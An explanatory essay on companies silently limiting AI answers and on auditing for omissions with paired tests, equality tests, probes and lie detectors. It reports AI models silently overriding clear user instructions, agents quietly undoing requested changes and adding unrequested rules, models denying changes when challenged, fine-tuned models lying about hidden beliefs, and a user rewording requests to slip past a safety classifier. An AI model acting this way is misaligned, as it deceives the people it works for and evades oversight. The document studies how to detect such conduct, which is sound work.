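The reasons behind the rules are a better guide than their wording. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest because people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them, and because Claude talks to so many people that a single kind of dishonesty can damage trust widely. A hidden edit damages that trust just as much as a dishonest model would. Publishing the rules also leads readers to expect that Claude will say when it isn't fully helping, just as a promise would. If Anthropic exempts its own edits, those readers are worse off than if it had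 published no rules.

### The case for secrecy

The argument for a hidden limit is that a company should withhold some content from some people, and that a visible limit shows those people where the boundary is, so a silent limit protects the content better.

Few people would deny that the first premise holds for something like a nerve agent recipe. It doesn't hold for the warning about blood thinners, which nobody needs protecting from, and critics of Fable's safeguard disputed whether it holds for AI research. An editor can't use the argument until she has shown that the content is dangerous.

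The second premise is largely true of notices on individual answers. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls a visible downgrade an "oracle" because anyone can use it to learn what the classifier catches. He quotes a user who said that Fable would help with his research as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used "improve". Mowshowitz suspects the user was joking or guessing, but someone with worse aims could try the same thing.

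Keeping a limit silent helps less when the person can easily check the answers. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has a 10% chance of getting past the filter. After 22 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. If the limit is visible, he knows at once which attempt succeeded. If it is silent, he has 22 fluent answers and has to test them. That could take three weeks if each test means training a model for a day, but perhaps only a few minutes if it means running a short program.

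So silence protects best when an answer is hard to check, which is also when an honest user is least likely to notice that something is missing. The farmer can't tell that the storage advice lacks a warning, and the gas could hurt him before he finds out. A company can't make an omission harder for the poisoner to detect without making it harder for the farmer too, unless it knows which of them is asking.

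A notice also needn't contain the details that make the content dangerous. It can name a broad subject, or the company can refuse the whole request. Either way, the farmer would know to ask someone else. But people could still use the responses as an oracle, because a refusal shows where the boundary is just as a notice does.

A company can make the oracle less useful by acting on accounts instead of answers. Mowshowitz suggests banning users or approving trusted ones in advance. If the company closed an account after five blocked attempts, the person in the example would have only a 41% chance of getting through first. But he could open another account. Mowshowitz also thinks bans are almost useless against foreign adversaries, whom Anthropic named as its main target. Approving users in advance is harder to evade, but it shuts out honest people who have no institution to vouch for them.

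### Suspicion and false alarms

A hidden limit can also affect people whose answers it never changes. Once users know that a company secretly weakens some answers, any odd result could be one of them. Understanding AI reported that after the announcement, some critics found it hard to trust any of Anthropic's releases, not just Fable. Mowshowitz argues that leaving people worried about sabotage on 3% of requests is far worse than openly downgrading 0.3% of them, even if the hidden limit affects only 0.03%.

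Anthropic's defence is that a silent limit can be narrower. This is the best argument for secrecy, because a broader filter interrupts honest users too.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 200 of every million requests come from people whom the company has good reason to stop, and that a silent filter and a visible one would both catch all of them. A silent filter that affects 0.03% of requests also weakens the answers to 100 honest ones. A visible filter ten times as broad interrupts 2,800 honest requests. If each interruption takes two minutes, honest users lose about 93 hours in total. If each weakened answer wastes an eight-hour working day, they lose 800 hours. The visible filter does less harm as long as a weakened answer wastes more than 56 minutes of an honest user's time on average.

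These numbers of honest users and hours are invented, and the comparison could come out differently. Interruptions may fall repeatedly on the same people, such as biologists who can hardly use the better model at all, and they lose far more than two minutes. But the calculation also leaves out suspicion, which counts against the silent filter. If 3% of requests leave someone wondering for a minute about a good answer, that adds 500 hours to the time lost to the silent filter.

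A visible filter's false alarms should also become rarer as users report them. According to the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, users can give feedback on mistaken switches in Anthropic's apps and appeal blocked API requests.

Mowshowitz has little patience with the angriest critics. He points out that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways that users can't see, often without knowing what its training has inhibited. If every inhibition needed a notice, no company could comply, because it can't disclose what it doesn't know. But an editor who built a vector to remove a particular subject knows what to disclose, and she would also know if she had removed the subject through ordinary training.

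He also asks whether the critics would expect a human executive assistant to do whatever they wanted. Most employers would accept an assistant who openly declined some tasks. They would mind much more if she accepted a task and secretly did it badly, which is closer to what Fable's users objected to.

### Consent through general terms

A company might reply that its users agreed to this by accepting its terms of service, and that the terms or a linked document explained that it limits some answers.

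People can consent to being deceived. A poker player who bluffs tries to give his opponents a false belief, and if they fold, he has deceived them. He hasn't wronged them, because they agreed to a game that includes bluffing. Likewise, even genuine consent to hidden omissions might excuse the deception without showing that there was none.

Consent can prevent deception when the person consenting knows enough. In a placebo-controlled drug trial, the researchers tell each participant that she has, say, an even chance of receiving a placebo, and she agrees not to know which treatment she gets. She isn't deceived about her tablets, because she doesn't assume they contain the drug. She knows which tablets might be placebos and how likely that is, and the researchers can tell her afterwards what she took.

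Someone who clicks "accept" without reading the terms has none of this knowledge. When she later receives version A, she is as likely as anyone to believe that the list is complete. If the editor wants her to believe it, she has been deceived in that answer, even though she accepted the terms. Few people's expectations change because of a document they haven't opened, but a user's own request can change them. In OpenAI's example, inventing statistics for a user who asked for them for a satirical article isn't lying, because that user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

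A user who has read the terms has had some warning, but how much depends on their wording. "We may limit some responses" applies to every answer, so it gives her no reason to doubt one more than another. Anthropic's original notice was better because it named frontier model development. It is harder to say that Anthropic deceived an engineer who had read that notice before asking about a pretraining pipeline.

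A warning about errors doesn't tell the reader that something is missing. ChatGPT shows a general reminder to check important facts, and a careful reader of version A might look up all three points and find them correct. Because the reminder is about mistakes in what the model wrote, she may not think to check for a fourth point that someone removed.

The terms may also affect who can complain. A developer who accepted the terms and then broke them by using Fable to build a competing model has little reason to complain that Anthropic failed to help him. He can still object if he paid for answers that Anthropic secretly made worse when it could have refused. An honest engineer whose request the filter caught by mistake has a stronger complaint, because she broke no terms.

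Many readers never accept the terms. OpenAI's October 2025 rules require "disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level" before a model covertly pursues a goal, and that level can be the developer instead of the user. A pharmacy that builds an app on another company's model may know about a limit and agree to it, but a patient who asks the app about her medicine has agreed at most to the pharmacy's terms and may not know which company made the model.

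## Detecting omissions from a model's answers

When a company gives no notice, outsiders who suspect an omission have little evidence except the model's answers. They need to find out whether something is missing, and then whether an edit removed it. Anyone can check in a minute whether version A leaves out the warning about blood thinners by comparing it with the leaflet in the medicine's box. But the comparison can't show whether an edit removed the warning, because an unedited model will also sometimes leave it out.

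### Why models overlook what is missing

Testers can't read millions of answers by hand, so they would like a second model to check them. Language models have been surprisingly bad at noticing omissions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. The two texts together averaged only about 5,000 tokens per task.

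The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its listed lines that were missing. A model that copied out the whole poem would find every missing line but score only about 18%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code.

The same kind of model is very good at spotting additions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored close to 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores on removed lines were 56.9 points lower on average. The choice of insertions may explain some of that gap, since a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a poem more than an extra line by the same poet would.

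Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which each layer draws on earlier tokens. A removed line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no tokens for the model to attend to. When they put a marker at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. That supports their explanation, although the markers also reveal exactly where the gaps are.

In one respect these tasks were much easier than checking version A, because the models had the complete original and a reader of version A does not. A simple program that compares two files line by line would have got everything right.

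The *AbsenceBench* scores date from mid-2025, and companies have since replaced most of those models. More recent evidence comes from a slightly different task. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, such as lists of synonyms. Some lists lacked correct entries, and others contained wrong ones. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times better at catching a wrong entry than a missing one. When two entries were missing, the models recovered them only 10–15% of the time, although they suggested about one addition per list even when the list was complete.

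A frontier model caught wrong entries only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as often as missing ones, a far more balanced ratio, but it was also more likely to suggest additions to complete lists. After adjusting for this, the researchers could not distinguish its detection of omissions from its false alarms. A judge that complains about every answer will be right about version A, but its complaint is not evidence that version A omits anything.

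### Checking one fact at a time

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes. In three published audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges can find these omissions by comparing a note with the transcript.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that differ in a single error. In 298 pairs, one note omits a fact that its twin states. In the other 202, one note contains an added or altered fact. The researchers then measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than its twin, where chance is 0.5. Eight judge designs did this at rates between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

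In practice a judge sees only one version of a note. In that setting, none of the eight designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones. The researchers tried new wording, voting among several verdicts and automatic optimisation of the prompt. These changed how readily the judge flagged notes, but didn't make its flags useful.

Detection improved when many narrow questions replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" The checker first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then looks for each of them in the note. A question such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" gives the model a specific fact to look for, which the open question does not. A pipeline that ran these steps separately caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt for the whole procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged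 6.2%.

Those rates are an improvement but still low. Suppose 100 notes out of 1,000 lack an important fact. The pipeline would flag about 25 of them, along with 24 of the 900 complete notes, so only about half of its flags would be correct. A note it passed would still have a 7.9% chance of lacking an important fact, compared with 10% before the check.

Both methods failed when the note still contained a restatement of the missing fact. Something similar could happen if an edit removed the warning about bleeding from the medicine answer but left a remark such as "tell your doctor what else you take". A checker that accepted any mention of other medicines would mark the warning as present.

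The medicine case also has no transcript, so the tester has to write the list of facts herself, from the leaflet or official guidance. She shouldn't assume that an expert's summary is complete. Fox and colleagues checked 98 reference notes from two public collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

Deciding which facts matter was also difficult. Two models that graded the importance of the same details agreed only slightly more than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66. The second comparison used different models and more items, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement, but writing one before seeing any answers would still be wise.

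### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Some models show their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who has no original answer for comparison can use that reasoning instead. If the reasoning mentions blood thinners and the answer doesn't, the tester knows what is missing and that the model had it available.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used this approach on DeepSeek-R1. They took 646 topics from an archive of material censored in China and asked the model, in Mandarin, to comment on each one. For every reply, they counted how many of the topic's keywords appeared in the reasoning and how many in the answer. If four appeared in the reasoning and one in the answer, the score was 25%.

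Only 12 topics produced an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained keywords but the answer contained none. This never happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the Suez Canal blockage. That could be chance, because a true rate of 11% would still produce no cases in 20 topics about one time in ten. But sensitive topics also had significantly lower scores overall.

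This measure finds answers that stray from their subject. It would miss version A, which names the medicine and discusses it at length. To catch version A, a tester would have to compare individual facts, as Fox's method does, with the model's reasoning in place of the transcript.

For a finer comparison, Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. On topics about particular events, words meaning "fact", "policy" and "transparency" were among those that often appeared only in V3's answer. But two models will phrase things differently even without censorship, so a missing word is weaker evidence than a missing fact. V3 might also share some of R1's restrictions, and the comparison would miss those.

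The audit is usually relevant to censorship that a model learned in training, which probably explains most of these answers. Qiu and colleagues do not settle whether the cause is the training data, later fine-tuning or a filter applied afterwards. Nothing in their results suggests steering or ablation.

An ablation could easily defeat this kind of check. If the ablation runs while the model reasons and while it answers, the warning may disappear from both, and the reasoning and the answer will match. A mismatch can therefore suggest an omission, but a match doesn't rule one out. The check also requires the company to show the full reasoning.

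### Counting how often a fact appears

To show that a system has been changed, the tester must compare it with another system. In a paired test, she gives the same questions to the suspected system and to a trusted reference, ideally an unedited copy of the same model. She uses the same settings and starts a new conversation each time. Someone who doesn't know which system wrote which answer then records whether each answer contains the listed fact.

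A single missing warning proves very little, because a reference that mentions the interaction in 95% of its answers will leave it out of one in 20 by chance. The tester has to ask repeatedly and compare the rates.

Suppose the suspected system mentions the interaction only 60% of the time, as it would if an edit removed the warning from a little over a third of its answers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates and p̄ their average. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed from each system:

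n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will find a difference between identical systems about one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, at 80%. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.60, n is about 21.1, so the tester needs 22 runs from each system.

A typical result would be 21 mentions out of 22 from the reference and 13 out of 22 from the suspected system. If the two had the same underlying mention rate, a gap at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

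| Reference mentions the fact | Suspected system mentions it | Runs needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 22 |
| 95% | 80% | 76 |
| 95% | 90% | 434 |

Five runs from each system would usually be enough to detect an edit that removes the warning every time. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the gap between the two systems' warning rates shrinks. An editor who wanted to avoid detection could therefore let most of the warnings through, although she would then hide the fact from fewer readers.

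Checking many facts makes a false alarm more likely. If the tester checks 20 facts at the 5% level and the systems are identical, she has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the checks are independent. She can reduce this chance by requiring stronger evidence for each fact. Dividing the 5% among the 20 facts raises the number of runs in the first row from 22 to 41.

These runs may all concern one question about one medicine. To claim that a system hides drug interactions in general, she needs to test many medicines, and repeating the same question 22 times doesn't do that.

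### Edits that rarely act

A tester who doesn't know where to look might send requests at random. Anthropic estimated that Fable's hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, her chance of meeting such an edit at least once in n requests is 1 − 0.9997ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests.

Even then she wouldn't know which of the 10,000 answers it was. If the model normally mentions a relevant fact 95% of the time, about 500 ordinary answers will also omit one. The edit would lower the mention rate by less than 0.03 percentage points, so she would need roughly nine million requests to each system to detect it from the overall rates alone.

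Guessing the subject works much better. If the edit acts on 30% of requests about training language models, a tester who sends nine such requests has a 96% chance of triggering it at least once. The general notice in Fable's system card would have helped a tester guess, because it named pretraining pipelines and chip design. Without such a hint, a tester could try subjects where the company has a commercial or political motive to omit information, then use paired tests on those that look suspicious.

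She also has to ask as an ordinary user would. A conditional edit may depend on how a request is worded, and a company that recognised the test could send her requests to an unedited model, which would be easy to do if a new account asked the same question hundreds of times.

### Testing whether two models are the same

Researchers have developed more general tests for a related problem. Many companies offer open models such as Llama through an API, and a customer may want to know whether she is getting the model its developer published. These tests look for any change in the answers, so she doesn't need a list of facts to check.

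Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the API and from a reference copy. They compare how similar answers are, on average, within each group and between the two groups. If both groups come from the same model, an API answer should resemble a reference answer as much as it resembles another API answer.

In a simplified version of the test, two answers are similar if both mention the interaction or both omit it. If 95% of reference answers and 60% of the suspected system's answers mention it, two reference answers are similar 90.5% of the time, two answers from the suspected system 52% of the time, and one from each 59% of the time. The test adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third, giving 0.905 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.59 = 0.245. Identical systems would give zero, apart from sampling noise. To judge whether 0.245 could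 be noise, the tester shuffles the labels on the answers many times and counts how often a random split produces a value at least as large.

A test that compares the text of answers position by position can detect changes that nobody thought to list. Gao and colleagues applied such a test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights.

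*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes another way to test whether an API runs the same model as the reference copy. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the API and many from the reference copy. The tester scores each answer, for instance by the probability the reference model assigns to its words, and ranks the API's answer among the others. If there are 99 reference answers and the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Over many prompts, its ranks should therefore be spread evenly, and bunching suggests that the models differ.

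This needs only one API answer per prompt, and the prompts can look like ordinary use, so a company would find it harder to recognise the test and switch models. But the score covers only the words in an answer. In version A, the three remaining points may be exactly what the reference would have written, and the only unlikely step is stopping after the third. That may hardly change the score of a long answer. A test for the missing fact would be more sensitive, if the tester knows which fact to look for.

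Both general tests can show that two systems differ without showing why. A company may have stored the weights at lower precision to save money, added a system prompt, or changed how the program picks each token. Any of these can change the answers even if no one tried to hide anything.

More importantly, both tests need a copy of the unedited model, and companies that keep their weights private don't offer one. A customer can compare a service that runs Llama with the weights Meta released, but can't do this for Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

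The available substitutes are imperfect. A tester could save a model's answers and repeat the questions months later, but the company may have updated the model for ordinary reasons. She could use a rival company's model, but it will have learned to answer differently. Mythos 5 would have been the best reference for Fable 5, but few outsiders had access to it.

### The same gap without a known edit

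*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) shows how easily ordinary behaviour can look like a hidden edit. AlShikh gave 15 models 145 lawful, clearly worded business tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy. A model could do what the user asked, or suggest changes separately from the draft. AlShikh counted how often it instead weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change.

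| Model | Silent overrides |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than Claude, average | 5.8% |

Excluding runs that produced no usable result raises the two Claude rates to 46.3% and 35.8%. The gap between the Claude models and the rest was especially wide in personnel work (66.7% versus 5.1%) and legal work (70.8% versus 19.9%). Because every model received the same tasks, AlShikh could compare them in pairs, looking only at tasks where one model made a silent change and the other didn't. The differences are much too large to be due to chance.

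AlShikh has a commercial interest in the result. Writer lists him as its chief technology officer and co-founder, and his speaker biography at MIT Technology Review mentions the company's own Palmyra language models. Writer sells AI to large businesses, which might use Claude for these tasks. The counts are still worth considering, but it would help if someone else repeated the grading, because deciding whether a draft has weakened an instruction can take judgement.

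Some overrides change content instead of omitting it, as when a model softens a payment clause rather than dropping it. The problem for the user is much the same, because she receives a finished draft and has no reason to think it departs from her request.

The study doesn't identify a cause. A hidden edit could produce such rates, but so could training that makes a model cautious about contracts and personnel matters. There is no evidence of an edit here. Comparing Claude with other companies' models can't distinguish these explanations, because those models differ from Claude in their training as well as in any edits.

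AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides over four turns of conversation. In about three quarters of these cases it admitted to having substituted its own judgement, and in a fifth it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. An admission of this kind is weak evidence about the cause. A model can see from the conversation that its draft doesn't match the request, and "I used my own judgement" is a natural thing to write whether or not an edit was responsible. (Whether models can report on edits to their own activations is a separate question.)

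A public dispute a few days earlier involved the same difficulty. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of trying to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, complained that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' stated skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. He posted records in which the agent seems to agree to one of his company's requests, then removes the change without reporting it.

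Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made for itself during a long task. He also told Schirano that Anthropic does not "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", but said it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training.

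That denial covers steering while the model runs, and the second part acknowledges a change to the weights. A user who gets poor advice on chip-level code can't tell from the answer whether the cause was steering, changed weights or an honest mistake. The complaints that Pearl collects are individual cases with nothing to compare them against, so they can show that Claude departed from a request but not that Anthropic made it do so. Anthropic's explanation is plausible for Kozloski's case, but outsiders can't check that either.

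### How much a gap says about its cause

The choice of reference model matters a great deal, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has edited its model to hide a certain fact. Her paired test will find a gap 80% of the time if there is an edit. If she has only another company's model for comparison, she might also find a gap 30% of the time without an edit, because the two models were trained differently. Finding a gap then raises the probability of an edit from 5% to only 12%. Repeating the test hardly helps, since the same difference in training would produce the same gap again.

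If she tested an unedited copy of the same model under the same conditions, she would find a gap by chance 5% of the time. One positive result raises the probability that the model was edited to 46%, and a second, independent one raises it to 93%.

She can also use the facts that the model still mentions to narrow down the cause. If mentions of drug interactions fall from 95% to 60% while the advice about food and rashes stays at 95%, a general loss of quality is an unlikely explanation. But the company could have trained the model to avoid drug interactions rather than edited its internals. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the model's answers with the edit switched on and off, which only the company can do for a closed model.

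## Evidence from inside the model

A model's activations can show a choice that its answer doesn't mention. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, questions along with two documents that disagreed. One document might say that Ireland gained independence in 1922, and the other might say 1985. The model usually picked one document's claim and stated it as fact. Only 10.9% of its answers acknowledged a conflict.

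Assefa and Cho subtracted the average activation for answers based on the first document from the average for answers based on the second. On new questions, an activation's position along the resulting direction showed which document the model was using, with an AUROC of 0.994. AUROC is the chance that a random second-document answer lies further along the direction than a random first-document one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score barely changed when they swapped the documents' order, so the direction follows the model's choice rather than a document's position or accuracy. They traced the direction to about 156 neurons, which responded more strongly when the documents disagreed than when they agreed.

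Steering along this direction changed which document the model used. Without steering, the model used the second document in 51.5% of 200 trials. Among trials with a clear answer, steering towards that document raised the share to 74.7%, and steering away lowered it to 32.2%. A random direction had almost no effect. In another small model, Gemma 3 1B, the activations revealed the choice nearly as well, but steering changed it in only 28 of 960 trials, compared with two for a random direction.

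It was harder to make Qwen mention the conflict. Qwen described the disagreement in 35.3% of 1,500 answers when the prompt included an explicit instruction to do so. Assefa and Cho found a separate direction for disclosure, in a later layer, but it predicted disclosure less well (0.77). They then steered 109 answers in which the model had not mentioned the conflict despite the instruction, and it did so in 29. Adding another vector, which discouraged the model from choosing one side, raised this to 46.

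An editor could reverse this method to suppress disclosure, as Assefa and Cho acknowledge. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such an edit, in which steering the model MiniMax-M2.5 along a "hiding" direction halved the share of outputs that disclosed a hidden directive, from 43.8% to 21.9%. An AI monitor still flagged about as many outputs, because the steering removed explicit disclosures but left other evidence in the text. The three points about the medicine in version A may contain no such evidence.

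### How a probe works

The source-choice direction is a simple probe. To train a more typical one, researchers run texts with and without some property through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b. For a new activation h, the probe's estimate is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose researchers train a probe for dangerous drug interactions on the toy model from earlier and get w = (1.8, 2.4) and b = −3. The unedited activation (2, 1) gives w·h + b = 3, a probability of 95%. The ablated activation (0.8, −0.6) gives −3, or 5%, so after the edit the model seems to be answering about a medicine with no dangerous interaction.

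The result therefore depends on where the auditor places the probe. In a layer before the ablation, the probe still gives 95%, so an answer without the warning looks suspicious. In a layer after it, the probe gives 5% and nothing seems wrong. If the editor has changed the weights instead, the concept may not be intact in any layer.

This probe also works only for drug interactions, so the auditor has to guess which subject is missing. A general dishonesty detector would be more convenient, and researchers have built many.

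### Why lie detectors fit omissions poorly

Most of these detectors look for lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) drops the intention to deceive from the traditional definition of lying but still requires a statement the model believes to be false. Version A contains no such statement, so even a perfect lie detector should not flag it.

Some researchers build this into their labels. Under the rules in *Telling FIBS* (2026), an answer that asserts nothing false counts as truthful even if it misleads through selective emphasis or by omitting "unrequested detail". A probe trained on such labels would learn to treat many half-truths as honest. (A user who asks what to know before taking a medicine has arguably requested the warning, but the three points still assert nothing false.)

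A lie detector has more to detect in Version D, because the "yes" is false. But if an ablation has removed the interaction from the model's computation, the model may not represent its "yes" as false, in which case the detector would be correct to report no lie.

Detectors are also unreliable on outright lies. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute prompted 31 open models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters to lie about facts the models knew, then tested whether four detectors could catch the lies. All four tended to do better on more capable models.

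They then fine-tuned 13 models to hide something without being prompted to. One of these models believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when translating her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they held the beliefs they denied. Three of the detectors did much worse on these models. The scores are medians of balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing again scores 0.5.

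| Detector | Method | Prompted lying | Trained lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Averages a probe's score over the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Asks the model if it lied and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Asks 50 unrelated questions and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer, scored 0.82 on trained lying. This score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

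A score of 0.65 is not much use for screening. A detector with that score might catch 40% of lies and wrongly flag 10% of honest answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, it would flag 1,030 answers, and only 40 of those would be lies.

When Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to keep the same secret about gender, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. This suggests that fine-tuning, rather than the topic, caused the probe's lower score on the trained models. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so this result is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect such edits. One of the trained behaviours, dodging requests that could increase animal suffering, is close to a silent omission. But the test questions asked the models directly about their hidden behaviour, so the models gave false denials that the detectors could pick up, as in version D.

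### What the probes respond to

Even a high score may not show that a probe detects lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes separated the characters' false answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones. However, the prompt alone was enough to tell them apart, because it assigned a character for all of the false answers and none of the true ones.

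The researchers then placed both the true and the false answers after the same character prompt. In another test, they made the false answer follow an instruction and the true one break it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model might give "[11]" or "(13)". The table shows AUROC scores for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0 means that the probe ranks every false answer as more truthful than every true one.

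| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | False answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Trained on DolusChat, a set of true and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the existing probes scored below chance on the instruction test, and the exception gave reversed results elsewhere. These probes seem to have learned partly to recognise whether the model is following instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that if the true answer is also the expected one in every training example, a probe can fit the data equally well by detecting either. The new probe's training data included cases where the true answer breaks an instruction, so its perfect score on the instruction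 test is unsurprising, but it also did best with the character prompts.

This is a particular problem for internal edits because a model under a steering vector may have no instruction to mislead anyone. A probe that has learned to detect obedience to such instructions may then have nothing to detect.

### Probes and omissions

A few researchers have included omissions in their work on probes. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on examples from DolusChat, about a third of which are omissions. They had initially left the omissions out because the full truth needed to label them is often unavailable. But their four test sets consist of false answers and denials, so they tested whether training on omissions helps to detect lies, not whether the probes detect omissions.

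In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe specifically to detect concealment. Their AI agents carried out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and reported back to the user. A report counted as concealment if it left out a material fact the agent already knew and either implied it was complete or should have disclosed that fact. This definition fits version A well. Real examples were scarce, so the researchers added synthetic ones. They call the probe experiment preliminary.

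Zhang and colleagues probe the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes the transcript, rather than those of the agent that wrote the report. Their probe may work when the transcript contains the concealed fact, such as an error message from a failed payment, but the transcript of version A never mentions blood thinners.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reports the nearest test to version A. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects censored in China and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. For a question about symbols used to remember the Tiananmen Square protests, the facts include candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of Tank Man. An answer that named only candles would be true but incomplete. For each fact, the researchers recorded whether the answer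 mentioned it, contradicted it or did neither, which separates omissions from falsehoods.

To test lie detectors, though, they grouped the answers more coarsely, counting an answer as untruthful if it had a low honesty score and mentioned no more than half the facts, whether or not it contradicted any. On the smaller model, a probe did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answer as if another model had written it. On the larger one, the probe did worse. These results mix omissions with falsehoods, so they don't show how well the probe would do on version A. Nobody appears to have published a test of a probe on true but incomplete answers caused by an internal edit.

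### Recovering the missing facts

Casademunt and colleagues were more successful at getting the models to state what they had left out. They fine-tuned the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. Each test question had about 17 relevant facts. Across ten answers to each question, the original model gave 26% of these facts and the retrained model gave 73%. The training examples contained none of them, so the model must have known them already.

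Simpler methods also helped. Putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt made the models more forthcoming, and this also worked on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Part of the effect may come from filling the prompt with earlier conversation, since ordinary exchanges unrelated to truthfulness helped too. No method removed every false answer.

An auditor could use similar methods in the medicine example. If a suspected model can be made to mention the blood thinners, the edit has blocked the warning without erasing the knowledge behind it, which matters when deciding who is to blame. Failure is harder to interpret because the edit may have erased the fact, the model may never have learned it, or the method may be too weak. Steering or ablation also stays active while the auditor questions the model, so it could block the fact every time even though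 the weights still contain it. The same problem arises when the auditor asks the model to judge its own answer. An auditor who could switch the edit off would avoid the problem in both cases.

### Can the edited model report the edit?

It would be simpler still if the model could report that someone had altered it. In *Steering Awareness*, researchers added vectors for concepts such as "London" to the activations of seven models and asked the models whether anything had been injected. Before training, the models rarely detected the injections. The researchers then trained them on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven raised a false alarm on the clean test inputs.

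The training taught the models to recognise a particular family of vectors. They also detected vectors computed in other ways at high rates if these pointed in similar directions, but almost never detected those that pointed elsewhere. Training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, although reducing the training's effect by a tenth recovered some of the loss without reducing detection.

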